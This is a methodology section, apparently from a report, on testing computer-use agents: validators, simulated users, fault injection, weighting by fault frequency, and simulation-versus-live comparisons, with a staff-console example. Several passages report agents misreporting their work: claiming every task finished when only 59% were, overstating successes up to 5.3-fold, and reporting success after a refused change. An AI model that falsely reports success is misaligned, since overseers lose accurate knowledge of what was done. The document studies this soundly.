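*WebArena Verified* tries to repair the original benchmark. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced text matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer. For tasks that change data, the revised validators check the data on the server. For the one agent they report on, wrong rejections fell by about 11%. They give no such figure for wrong acceptances.

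The download page, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, says the validators also use recorded network traffic. The traffic can show which changes the agent's browser requested, but a request alone doesn't prove that every connected system made the change.

The new scoring rules can also reject answers because of their formatting. Agents must answer in a fixed data format, which ServiceNow defends on the grounds that modern language models rarely struggle with it. Xie and colleagues used the revised benchmark to test a small model they had trained on their website copies. Of its answers to 325 tasks that asked for information, 39 passed under the strict rules and 105 passed when the researchers ignored formatting. Formatting errors are real failures if another program will read the agent's answers, but they matter much less if the agent reports to a manager in ordinary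 English.

A company can test its validator before it tests any agent. A person carries out a few runs with known outcomes, and the validator scores them. For Barlow, these might include:

- removing his groups before disabling his account, which should pass;
- disabling Thomas Barlow from the warehouse, which should fail;
- disabling the right account but also deleting the mailbox, which should fail;
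- changing nothing and reporting success, which should fail.

### Simulated people

An agent sometimes has to ask a question, such as which Tom Barlow is leaving. In a simulation, a language model often plays the person who answers. To find out whether this affects the result, researchers have real and simulated people do the same tasks with the same agent.

Two studies from 2026 made this check with τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers through a text chat and changes orders or bookings by calling software functions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 shop and airline tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the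 general-purpose models than with people.

The simulated customers were often easier to serve. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. The researchers combined behaviour, task success and customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

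In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to act more like a person, with instructions based on the study's findings, made some of its habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's validator. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that the validator marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that it passed. Their ratings can't replace the validator's results, because a customer doesn't see the database. Similarly, a manager could be satisfied with the agent's reply even though Barlow still has access.

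Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels according to how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and measured the average error as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

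Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human runs at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation. Its success rate on tasks at the 60% level in simulation fell to 39.0% with people.

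The choice of tasks fixed the simulated average at 50%, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. The overall gap was only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Part of the error at the extremes may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. With only five runs, an agent can fail a task every time by bad luck, and it will then probably do better on that task in any new test, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer.

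The results also differed by dialect. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of runs with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

The same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks also depended on which model simulated the customer, ranging from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

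Neither study involved an agent that operates a screen, and Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not extend to web tasks. In τ-bench, the agent has to get most of what it needs from the conversation, whereas the staff-account agent often gets a complete instruction and may never ask anything. The 14-point difference therefore can't be used to estimate the error in a console test. Results from a simulated manager are most likely to be misleading in tasks where the agent has to ask a question, and the company can have real managers repeat a few of those tasks.

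### The staff console

An audit should list the specific ways a simulator differs from the original, as Feng and colleagues do. They state that their simulated apps cover only the functions their tasks need, leave out live feeds and personal recommendations, don't reproduce slow networks or pages that fail to load, and contain less data than a long-time user would have. They also admit that they measured the apps' behaviour only indirectly.

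They argue that these simplifications have little effect on whether an agent can make a required change. That may be true for sending a message to a named contact, but the argument is less convincing for a console, where the amount of data affects whether the agent finds the right Barlow. The company should therefore also record the likely effect of each difference.

The company in the example has a vendor test account and a small replica for faults. Its audit might include these invented findings:

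| Difference from the live console | Likely effect on the result | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The replica has no "Delete user" button | Hides a possible mistake | Adds the button |
| The test account contains no former employees | Makes the right person easier to find | Adds 600 invented leavers |
| The agent's test role can edit administrators' accounts | Lets it finish tasks that the live console would refuse | Matches the live role, except in tasks that test whether the agent exceeds its instructions |
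| The simulated manager gives Barlow's staff number unasked | Removes the need to ask which Barlow | Has real managers answer in 20 runs |

Two other differences need more work. The first is delayed revocation. Disabling an account on the live console blocks new logins immediately, but suppose the company finds that devices already signed in can read mail for another hour. The invented staff in the test account have no devices, so an agent that skips "Sign out everywhere" would still pass.

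To test this step, the company signs in two devices as Barlow before each run. The validator tries to open his mail from both devices when the agent reports that it has finished, and again an hour later. If the first attempt succeeds and the second fails, the agent has disabled the account but was wrong to say that Barlow no longer had access.

The other difference is that the test account isn't connected to payroll, the door-badge system or a file-sharing service where Barlow has a separate login. An export from the console could look perfect even though Barlow could still enter the building and download files. The company could build stand-ins that record the messages the console sends to payroll and the badge system. These would show whether the console sent the right message, but not whether the real system would act on it. The file-sharing service receives no messages from the console,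 so the company would need a second test account and a task that tells the agent to use it. Without these additions, the results support only a claim about changes inside the console.

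## Adding the faults and changes of live systems

An audit lists how a simulator differs from the live system, but it doesn't show how much each difference affects the agent's performance. To find out, testers can add one of the missing faults or changes to the simulator and see whether the agent does worse. Researchers call such an addition a perturbation.

### Testing one change at a time

Testers run the agent on a task in the unmodified simulator, then restore the starting state and have it repeat the task with one perturbation added. Agents' results vary from run to run, so both versions need several runs. If the staff-account agent removes Barlow's access in 46 of 50 ordinary runs but only 30 of 50 runs in which its session expires, the fault lowers its success rate by 32 percentage points.

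*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to add faults to agent systems, defining each fault by where it happens, what triggers it and what it does. For Barlow, the session might end on the console's server the first time the agent clicks "Save". An agent's action is a better trigger than a clock, because a fast agent could finish before a fault set for the third minute.

The same system records each fault that takes effect. Without that record, testers might credit an agent with surviving an expired session when it never reached the "Save" button. Excluding runs in which the fault never occurred would also mislead, because it would remove runs in which the agent got lost early from the perturbed results but not from the ordinary ones. It is safer to report the success rate both for all runs and for those in which the fault occurred.

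Testers also need to know that the perturbed task is still possible. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had computer science graduate students attempt the same perturbed tasks as the agents. The students passed every checkpoint, and even the most disruptive perturbation increased their average number of actions from 7 to only about 10.

Finally, testers should record what the agent saw after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but give the agent different information. After a failed save, one agent might return to Barlow's record, see his four groups still there and wrongly report success anyway. Another might fail without ever opening a page that shows the groups.

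### Kinds of perturbation

Six kinds of perturbation cover most of what a staff console is likely to do to an agent.

| Perturbation | Example in the Barlow task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or failed loading | The list of groups takes 20 seconds to appear | Wait or reload, and not read an empty list as "no groups" |
| Expired session | The login page appears when the agent clicks "Save" | Ask for the login code, then check which changes the console saved |
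| Unexpected pop-up | A maintenance notice covers "Disable account" | Close the notice and carry on |
| Altered layout or wording | "Disable account" becomes "Suspend user" and moves into a menu | Find it, and not choose "Delete user" instead |
| Changed data | A second Tom Barlow joined yesterday | Tell the two apart, or ask |
| Another person's edit | A colleague adds Barlow to a fifth group while the agent has his record open | Notice the fifth group before reporting that the job is done |

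Only some of these faults clear when the agent tries again. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on lasting obstacles such as login walls and removed pages. Each request in its simulated environment has three versions: one with no obstacle, one with an obstacle and a legitimate way round it, and one with an obstacle and no way round it, where the agent should stop and explain why. Average success fell from 89.4% without obstacles to 43.7% with them. Agents rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could remove the obstacle. Most tasks involved finding information, so the drop may be a different size in a console, but an expired session that needs a code from somebody's phone is the same kind of obstacle.

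There is much less research on simultaneous edits. Neither *StressWeb* nor the other interface studies described below test them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software functions, includes out-of-date data among its faults. This is similar but doesn't cover conflicts between two people's changes.

A company would therefore have to build this test itself. A script could act as the second administrator and edit Barlow's record as soon as the agent opens it. Testers would first need to check whether the live console rejects the agent's later save, combines the two changes or overwrites the second administrator's edit, and make the test do the same. The edit can also change the correct result. If the second administrator moves Barlow's leaving date to next month, the agent should no longer disable his account today, and the validator has to allow for that.

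### Network and page faults

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes a tool that adds faults to existing benchmarks without changing the websites or the agent's code. It places a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts each response, then either passes it on unchanged or alters it. Testers choose which pages to affect and when, for instance on the first visit, on every third visit or at random.

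The researchers tested three faults:

- A network error delays the page by 10 seconds and shows an error page in its place.
- A server error returns the standard code 500, which means that something went wrong on the website's side.
- A JavaScript failure delays the scripts that make a page work, so that some images or buttons are broken or missing.

The researchers tested three agents, all using GPT-4o: SteP on 660 WebArena tasks, *REAL*'s demonstration agent on all 112 *REAL* tasks, and WebVoyager's own agent on all 643 WebVoyager tasks. They also repeated the network and server tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The "no fault" runs went through the proxy too, so the proxy itself can't explain the differences.

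| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| *REAL* | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up after network errors, and its average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. These shorter runs were also faster and cheaper, so a company that tracked only cost might mistake them for an improvement. On WebVoyager, network errors lengthened runs from 17.1 steps to 24.4.

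WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its software sends it to Google when a page fails, and it can often continue from there. Going to Google wouldn't help the staff-account agent, since Barlow's record exists only in the console.

The benefit of the refresh instruction is less certain than the table suggests. On *REAL*, the difference between 4.5% and 3.6% is one task. For server errors on WebVoyager, the table shows a gain of 11 points, but the text of *WAREX* gives 0.25%.

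JavaScript failures had little effect on WebVoyager, where success rose by 2%, but reduced it on the other two benchmarks. Kara and colleagues attribute this partly to live websites loading many scripts, so delaying five of them matters less than it does on a simple copy. The same fault can therefore be more severe in a simulator than on the site it imitates.

These results come from an old model that scored low even without the faults, so the 70% relative fall on WebArena is a loss of about 57 tasks out of 660. Kara and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each task. The study is good evidence that ordinary network faults can stop an agent, but a company would have to repeat the test to learn how a current agent reacts.

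In a separate test on *REAL*, a pop-up offered the agent a prize unrelated to its task. Of the three models tested, GPT-4o accepted in 109 of 112 tasks, and the one that accepted least often did so in 97. Accepting took the agent to an unrelated website. Some agents recognised that they were on the wrong site and tried to leave, while others carried on with their task there.

For the staff console, the company could place a proxy in front of the vendor's test account, if the vendor permits it, and delay pages or return errors without the vendor's help. The proxy could produce some of the faults for which the company had planned to build a small replica.

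The proxy could also produce two kinds of failed save that look identical on the screen. It could block the request before it reaches the console, so nothing changes, or it could let the request through and replace the reply with an error, so the change is made anyway. Disabling Barlow's account twice does no harm, but if an agent is creating an account for a new employee, trying again after the second kind of failure might leave two accounts.

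### Changes to the interface

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six imitation websites in Russian with interchangeable controls. In one version of a task, the agent buys a rail ticket and picks the date from a pop-up calendar, while in another it enters the date in a form field. The instruction and success conditions stay the same. The websites record each meaningful action, such as choosing a date or adding an item to the basket, in the same format whichever control the agent uses, and the validator reads only those records.

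The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, made from 25 of the originals. Of the variants, 82 change a single setting, though for 12 of these the setting is just a dark colour theme. Emelyanov and colleagues define an agent's sensitivity to a control $w$ as

$$\Delta_w = S(D_w) - S(V_w)$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $D_w$ is the set of original tasks that have a variant for that control, and $V_w$ is the set of those variants. Using only the matching originals prevents a difference in the mix of tasks from looking like a difference between controls.

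*WebPageBench* is a well-designed way to measure sensitivity to controls, but no such measurements have been published so far. It reports one score across all 152 tasks for each of 24 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to the browser, from a single run of each. The best combination, Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus, scored 82.2%, but that score doesn't show whether the agent did better with the calendar or the form field.

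Its results do show why testers should record what an agent claims separately from what it did. GPT-5.6-luna, also with OpenManus, declared every task finished, but according to the records it had finished only 59%. In *StressWeb*, perturbations widened the gap between claimed and actual success, and in the worst case agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, reports results for individual variations in the look and content of applications. The researchers built six simple applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and ran seven agents on them more than 10,000 times. The 15 main tasks take only a few steps, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. Each application appeared in eight versions: the default, three with a different look, and four with different content, such as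 German text, long descriptions or text meant to mislead the agent.

Their best-known result is that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version it was tested on, excluding tasks it did not solve in any version. Over all tasks, the range was 2% to 29%.

| Agent's model | Default version | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (hard-to-read font) |
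| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (hard-to-read font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |

The two strongest models varied much less than the headline figure suggests. GPT-4o did worst in the default version and best with a font chosen to be difficult, so much of its six-point range may be chance. UI-TARS's fall from 41% to 5% is too large to dismiss as chance. It works only from screenshots, which may be why a dark theme affected it so badly.

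The applications are also much simpler than a staff console. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) credits *OpenApps* with varying each factor separately and checking the whole stored state, but notes that the applications lack the depth of commercial software and that nobody separately checked for faulty tasks.

Changing how a control works may hurt an agent's performance more than changing how it looks. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks. The models passed about 54% of checkpoints on the unperturbed sites, 46% when the layout was distorted and 43% with pop-ups. When some buttons needed a double click, they passed 31% if the page said so and 26% if it didn't. Few real consoles would make that change, but the result shows how much an agent's performance can drop when a familiar action stops working.

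### Weighting results by how often faults occur

A perturbation test shows how sensitive an agent is to a particular fault. To predict how well the agent will do in actual use, testers also need to know how often that fault occurs there.

Researchers usually choose how often faults occur in published tests. In *StressWeb*, actions fail with probability 0.35. If that applies to every action, a person following a seven-step route has a 5% chance ($0.65^7$) of finishing without a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds faults to 20% of an agent's function calls by default. But its code then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. Neither paper's fault rate is an estimate of how often faults occur on a real system.

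A company can count many faults in its console's logs. It should measure the share of tasks affected, not the share of clicks, and use tasks that last as long as the agent's will. An agent that takes ten minutes to do a job will run into more expired sessions than an administrator who takes two.

Suppose the company has invented-case results for four faults and has counted how often each occurs:

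| Condition | Share of live tasks | Success in the test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 80% | 94% | 75.2 points |
| Slow loading | 10% | 88% | 8.8 points |
| Pop-up | 5% | 80% | 4.0 points |
| Expired session | 4% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| Another person's edit | 1% | 30% | 0.3 points |

The expected success rate is the sum of the contributions:

$$\hat{s} = \Big(1 - \sum_i f_i\Big)s_0 + \sum_i f_i s_i = 90.3\%$$

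Here $f_i$ is the share of tasks with fault $i$, $s_i$ is the success rate with that fault, and $s_0$ is the success rate with no fault. A plain average of the five test results would be 68.4%, but it would treat faults as far more common than they are on this console.

The weights also help the company decide what to fix. The agent does worst when another person edits the record, but expired sessions account for almost half of the 3.7 points lost to faults because they are four times as common as those edits. If sessions expired in 20% of tasks instead of 4%, the expected success rate would fall to about 83%.

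The calculation assumes that an added fault affects the agent in the same way as the real fault would. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of faults in agents' software, cautions that its simulated crashes aren't equivalent to power cuts or hardware failures.

It also assumes that no task has two faults at once. On a real console, slow loading makes a task take longer, which makes the session more likely to expire. If half of the expired sessions occur in tasks that also have slow loading, 2% of all tasks would have both faults. The company hasn't tested that combination, so the agent's success rate on those tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%. The expected rate would then lie between 89.4% and 91.4%, a range that is narrow only because few tasks have both faults.

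Tests of single faults don't reliably predict the effect of a combination. In another *OpenApps* test, Ullrich and colleagues varied both the colour theme and the screen resolution for UI-TARS. The dark theme cut its success rate from 69% to 6% at 1920 × 1080 pixels, but only from 63% to 61% at 1280 × 720. The company should therefore directly test any pair of faults that occur together in its logs.

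Faults can also hit many tasks at once. If most of a year's expired sessions fall on one afternoon when forty people are leaving, about twenty of those people could keep their access, even though the year's average success rate is still 90%.

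## Running the same tasks in simulation and live

Even carefully weighted fault tests only forecast live performance, because they all run in a simulator. A company can check the forecast directly with a paired comparison, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks in the simulator and on the live system. Using the same tasks matters because tasks vary so much in difficulty. If the company ran sixty tasks in its vendor test account and a different sixty on the live console, a lower live score might only mean that the live tasks were harder.

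### Matching the two sides

Each live task needs the same instruction as its simulated version and an equivalent starting state. If Barlow has four group memberships and two signed-in devices in the test account, the person whose access the agent removes on the live console should have them too. The company can create fictional employees in the live directory for this, with safeguards so that a mistake can't lock out anyone real. They would be listed among four thousand real employees, so the agent would still have to find the right person.

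Simulated and live tasks can't always be matched exactly. *MobileGym* compared simulated phone apps with a real phone, and the two differed in their app data and in some of the contacts and places named in the tasks. Testers should list such differences before the first run, so that they don't look for them only after a disappointing result.

The agent's account needs the same role and settings in simulation and live, and the agent needs the same model version, instructions, tools, screenshot size and step limit. The rules for stopping a run also need to match, though they are easy to overlook. In *MobileGym*'s comparison, the simulator ended a run after ten identical actions in a row, while the phone runs continued to the step limit. The untrained agent's failed attempts at tasks that required it to change something took about 17 steps in the simulator and 38 on the phone. The different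 stopping rules probably had little effect on success, since an agent that has repeated the same action ten times seldom recovers, but they mean that the lengths of failed runs can't be compared.

An approval step can also make simulated and live results differ. If an administrator must approve each change on the live console, a refusal could hide a mistake that would have counted against the agent in the test account. The validator should therefore score the changes the agent proposed, and testers should separately record which ones the administrator allowed.

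The same validator should score the simulated and live runs. Where it can't read the live system, people can judge the records from both, preferably without knowing which records are live. Testers should alternate between simulated and live runs over the same few days. If they finish all the simulated runs in March and start the live ones in April, the effect of a software update in between would look like a simulation-to-deployment gap.

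### Calculating the gap

Suppose the company runs 60 account tasks once on each side, with these results:

| | Passed live | Failed live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in the simulator | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Failed in the simulator | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 17 | 60 |

The agent passed 86.7% of the tasks in the simulator and 71.7% live, so the gap is 15 points. The 45 tasks with the same result on both sides cancel out, which leaves the 12 that passed only in the simulator and the 3 that passed only live:

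$$\hat G = \frac{12 - 3}{60} = 0.15$$

A different set of 60 tasks would have given a somewhat different gap between the simulated and live pass rates. To estimate how different, we can give each task a value of 1 if the agent passed only in the simulator, −1 if it passed only live, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap, 0.15. Fifteen of the values are 1 or −1, and squaring either gives 1, so the average square is 15/60, or 0.25. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, $0.25 - 0.15^2 = 0.2275$.

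The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one set of tasks to another, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of tasks. In terms of the counts in the table, that is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{60}\sqrt{15 - \frac{81}{60}} = 0.062$$

where 15 is the number of mismatches and 81 is the square of 12 − 3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 to 27 points. The data are compatible with a gap small enough to ignore and with one that would rule out release.

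Pairing the results by task gives a standard error of 6.2 points, compared with 7.3 if the company had treated the two sets as unrelated. The number of tasks matters more than pairing here. With the same pattern of results, the company would need about 350 tasks to narrow the interval to 5 points on either side.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when there are few mismatches. By an exact calculation, if each of the 15 mismatches were equally likely to fall either way, they would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 about 3.5% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the company's result.

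Both calculations assume the tasks are independent. If twenty of the sixty are the same request with different names, or if a live outage ruins ten runs in one afternoon, the true uncertainty is larger. The company could reduce this by using many kinds of request and spreading the live runs over several days.

The table also shows how well one simulated result predicts the live result for the same task. The agent passed live in 40 of the 52 cases where it passed in the simulator (77%), and in 3 of the 8 where it failed in the simulator.

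### Separating the gap from run-to-run variation

Some of the 15 mismatches may not be caused by the live console, because an agent can pass a task in one simulator run and fail it in the next. To find out how common this is, the company can run all 60 tasks in the simulator again. Suppose five tasks have a different result the second time. If the company can also repeat the live runs, suppose seven differ there.

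The reruns give the number of mismatches to expect from variation alone. Suppose the agent passes a given task with probability $p$ in the simulator and $q$ live. Two simulated runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, two live runs with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one run of each with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

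If a task is equally easy in the simulator and live, the expected excess is zero. The company's repeated runs differed on an average of six tasks, and the simulator and the live console disagreed on 15, so the excess is nine.

That number helps to show how the gap is distributed across tasks. If every task were 15 points less likely to succeed live, the expected excess would be only $60 \times 0.15^2$, or about 1.4 mismatches. If nine tasks always passed in the simulator and always failed live, while the rest were unaffected, the excess would be nine. Both patterns produce the same 15-point gap, but the company's results look much more like the second. The sample is small, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that the company should look for specific causes rather than a general decline.

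The reruns have to cover every task. If the company retried only the 17 tasks that had failed live and counted a pass on either attempt, the agent would get two chances at those tasks live but only one in simulation. Some of the failures would disappear by luck, and the gap would seem to shrink.

### Finding the cause of each mismatch

Next, somebody compares the two records for each mismatch and finds the first point where they diverge in a way that matters. For the company, the review might produce these results:

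| What happened | Passed only in the simulator | Passed only live | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong one of two people with similar names | 4 | 0 | Data |
| The session expired before the agent saved | 2 | 0 | Live fault |
| The live console refused a change and the agent reported success | 1 | 0 | Permissions |
| The validator read the record before the console had finished saving | 2 | 0 | Scoring |
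| An earlier run had left a change in the test account | 0 | 1 | Simulator fault |
| The reviewer found no relevant difference | 3 | 2 | Probably run-to-run variation |

Only errors in the test itself justify changing a result. The two live runs that the validator checked too early were actually passes, and the company should repeat the simulated run that started from the wrong state. If that run passes, 10 tasks will have passed only in the simulator and 2 only live, and the gap will fall to 13.3 points, with an interval from about 2 to 24.

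The five unexplained mismatches stay in the calculation because the standard error already accounts for variation. The reviewer should also check some of the 40 tasks that passed both in simulation and live, because a validator can wrongly accept a run there too.

Whether to count the expired sessions depends on the test's purpose. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's MAI-UI team describes training and testing an agent on a system of more than 100 phones. A model judge reads the full record of each run and decides whether the agent succeeded, the agent failed, or the environment failed, for example because of a network error or an unavailable service. Confirmed environment failures go to a maintenance queue.

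This makes sense for training, where an agent shouldn't be penalised for a broken phone. But the staff-account agent will face expired sessions in deployment. If the company removed those runs, its live score would apply only to a console on which sessions never expire. The company can report a second score without those runs, as long as the first includes them.

A reviewer's explanation is still a hypothesis. The company can test it by adding the suspected cause, such as another person with a similar name, to the simulator. If the failure appears only with this addition, the explanation is probably right, and the simulator now includes a condition it had lacked.

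A comparison can also reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. In one *MobileGym* phone task, the agent had to publish a post in a Reddit community that required a tag on every post. Before training, the agent pressed the disabled "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After training in simulation, where it had not met this requirement, it noticed that the tag was compulsory, added one and finished in 22 steps. Each version was run only once, so this is better evidence that the live app contained an unexpected obstacle than that training reliably teaches agents to overcome it.

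### What lies behind *MobileGym*'s small gap

*MobileGym*'s comparison has the same basic design as the company's. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 59 tasks before and after training it in the simulator. They ran each version four times per task in the simulator but only once on a real phone. The model's pass rate was 33.9% in the simulator and 32.2% on the phone before training, and 76.7% and 72.9% afterwards. The gaps between simulator and phone, 1.7 and 3.8 points, amount to about one task and two tasks.

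The researchers call the experiment an "existence proof" that behaviour learned in the simulator can carry over to a phone, and say it isn't a comprehensive study of the gap between the two. That caution is justified because each of the 59 tasks was attempted live only once. Even six mismatches would give the estimate a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

The small gaps also hide larger ones. Some tasks required the agent to find information and report it. In the simulator it had to enter the answer in a form, but on the phone it could just state it. *MobileGym* gives separate results for 12 of these tasks, and subtracting them from the totals gives the results for the other 47.

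| | Simulator | Phone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 12 answer tasks | 2.1% | 25.0% | −22.9 points |
| Before training, other 47 tasks | 42.0% | 34.0% | 8.0 points |
| After training, 12 answer tasks | 79.2% | 83.3% | −4.2 points |
| After training, other 47 tasks | 76.1% | 70.2% | 5.9 points |

Before training, the agent did much worse in the simulator than live on the 12 answer tasks and noticeably better on the rest, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. *MobileGym* suggests that the form was an extra obstacle for the weaker agent. The choice of tasks probably contributed too, because these 12 were among those that the untrained agent had passed at most once in four simulated runs. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so a new attempt would tend to go better, whether simulated or live.

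Scoring errors were also as large as the gap. A program checked the final state in the simulator, but a model, Qwen3.6-Plus, judged the phone runs. People reviewed all 118 phone runs and found 12 wrong verdicts, eight of them failures that the model had marked as passes. The published figures include these corrections. Without them, the gap before training would have been about −3.4 points instead of 1.7, and the agent would have seemed to do better on the phone than in simulation. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also made 12 errors, though not all on the same runs.

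The choice of the 59 tasks limits the result further. *MobileGym*'s full test set has 256 tasks, and the researchers chose from them based on the agent's results in the simulator. Of the 189 tasks on which both versions passed at most one run in four, they kept only a random sample of 15. Neither version passed any of the 15 on the phone, which fits the simulated results. But with so small a sample, the true success rate on the phone for the excluded tasks could still be as high as about 18%. Tasks that an agent fails in the simulator but passes live would be in this group.

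The researchers also dropped eight tasks they couldn't reproduce on the phone. Three would have changed an account irreversibly, one would have used something up, and four needed a starting state they couldn't create. This omission is important for the staff console because irreversible account changes are what the company is worried about.

### Training gains and test scores

*MobileGym*'s best-known figure is that the phone retained 95.1% of the improvement from training. Retention compares the live improvement with the simulated one:

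$$\text{retention} = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{S_1 - S_0} = \frac{72.9 - 32.2}{76.7 - 33.9} \approx 0.95$$

Here $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the simulated scores before and after training, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the live ones. Retention measures whether the gap between simulated and live scores stayed the same, not how large it was. An agent that improved from 60% to 80% in a simulator and from 30% to 50% live would retain 100% of its gain, but its simulated score would still be 30 points above its live score.

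A company that trains agents may care mainly about retention, since it wants to know whether simulated practice is worth paying for. The company with the staff console, which isn't training a model, needs to know whether its test account score is close to its live score.

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that training helped, but the gap between simulated and live scores widened. The study used mini-apps for shopping, food delivery and public services inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. For each task, an existing agent first tried the real mini-app. A coding model then used the recorded screens to build a small web application for that task alone, with a program that checked the result. The coding model had up to five attempts to make a copy that passed its own test. About 17% of the copies never passed, but the researchers kept the last version of those too.

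They trained an agent on 969 tasks and tested it on 149 others, both in copies and in the live mini-apps, where people judged the results. They also tested an untrained version and one trained in the live mini-apps. Converted from percentages, the numbers of tasks passed were:

| Training | Copies, scored by program | Copies, scored by model judge | Live, scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 95 | 55 |
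| In live mini-apps, with a model judge | 66 | 95 | 61 |
| In copies, with a model judge | 71 | 104 | 62 |
| In copies, with a program | 73 | 107 | 63 |

The agent trained in copies with a program had never used the live mini-apps, yet it passed eight more live tasks than the untrained version. This suggests practice in copies can be useful. The evidence would be convincing if training gained eight tasks and lost none, but the same net gain from 19 gains and 11 losses could easily be chance.

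In the copies, the same agent gained 15 tasks, so only about half of the improvement carried over to live testing. The gap between the simulated and live scores widened from 3 tasks to 10, or from 2.0 to 6.7 percentage points. Anyone who assumed the gap would stay the same after training would have overestimated the live score.

Cao and colleagues emphasise that training in copies beat training in the live mini-apps by 3.27%, a relative figure that amounts to two tasks out of 149. They attribute the gap to slow networks, unstable apps and errors by the model judge during live training, but it is too small to need an explanation. The stronger argument for training in copies is that it did about as well at far lower cost. They put the cost of live training at $240 a step, mostly for renting phones, whereas building all 1,118 copies cost about $302 in total.

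The choice of judge affected the scores more than the choice of environment did. In the copies, the model judge passed 95 of the untrained agent's runs, while the program passed 58. The model judge also gave the same score to the untrained agent and the one trained in live mini-apps, although their live scores differed by six tasks. If a company scores its simulated runs with a model judge and its live runs with people, most of the apparent gap could come from the difference in judges.

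### What "real-world" can mean

Some studies report "real-world" results without running an agent on a live system. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trains agents in a simulator whose invented screens are linked in a tree and filled with randomly named icons. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6. The researchers then test whether the training carries over to what they call real-world tasks.

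Their first real-world test uses 1,569 samples from four public collections of saved phone and web screens. In each sample, the agent sees one screen and an instruction and chooses the next action. It was right on 64% of clicks and 92% of typing actions, although the simulator had never required it to type. These results suggest that the agent learned something about real screens, but as in any test on saved pages, it never had to deal with the consequences of a wrong click.

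An agent's score on single decisions can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. One agent trained through repeated interaction scored 63% when the researchers tested it one decision at a time on prepared routes through unfamiliar parts of the simulator. When it had to find its own way, it reached the right page on the first attempt in only 17% of tasks.

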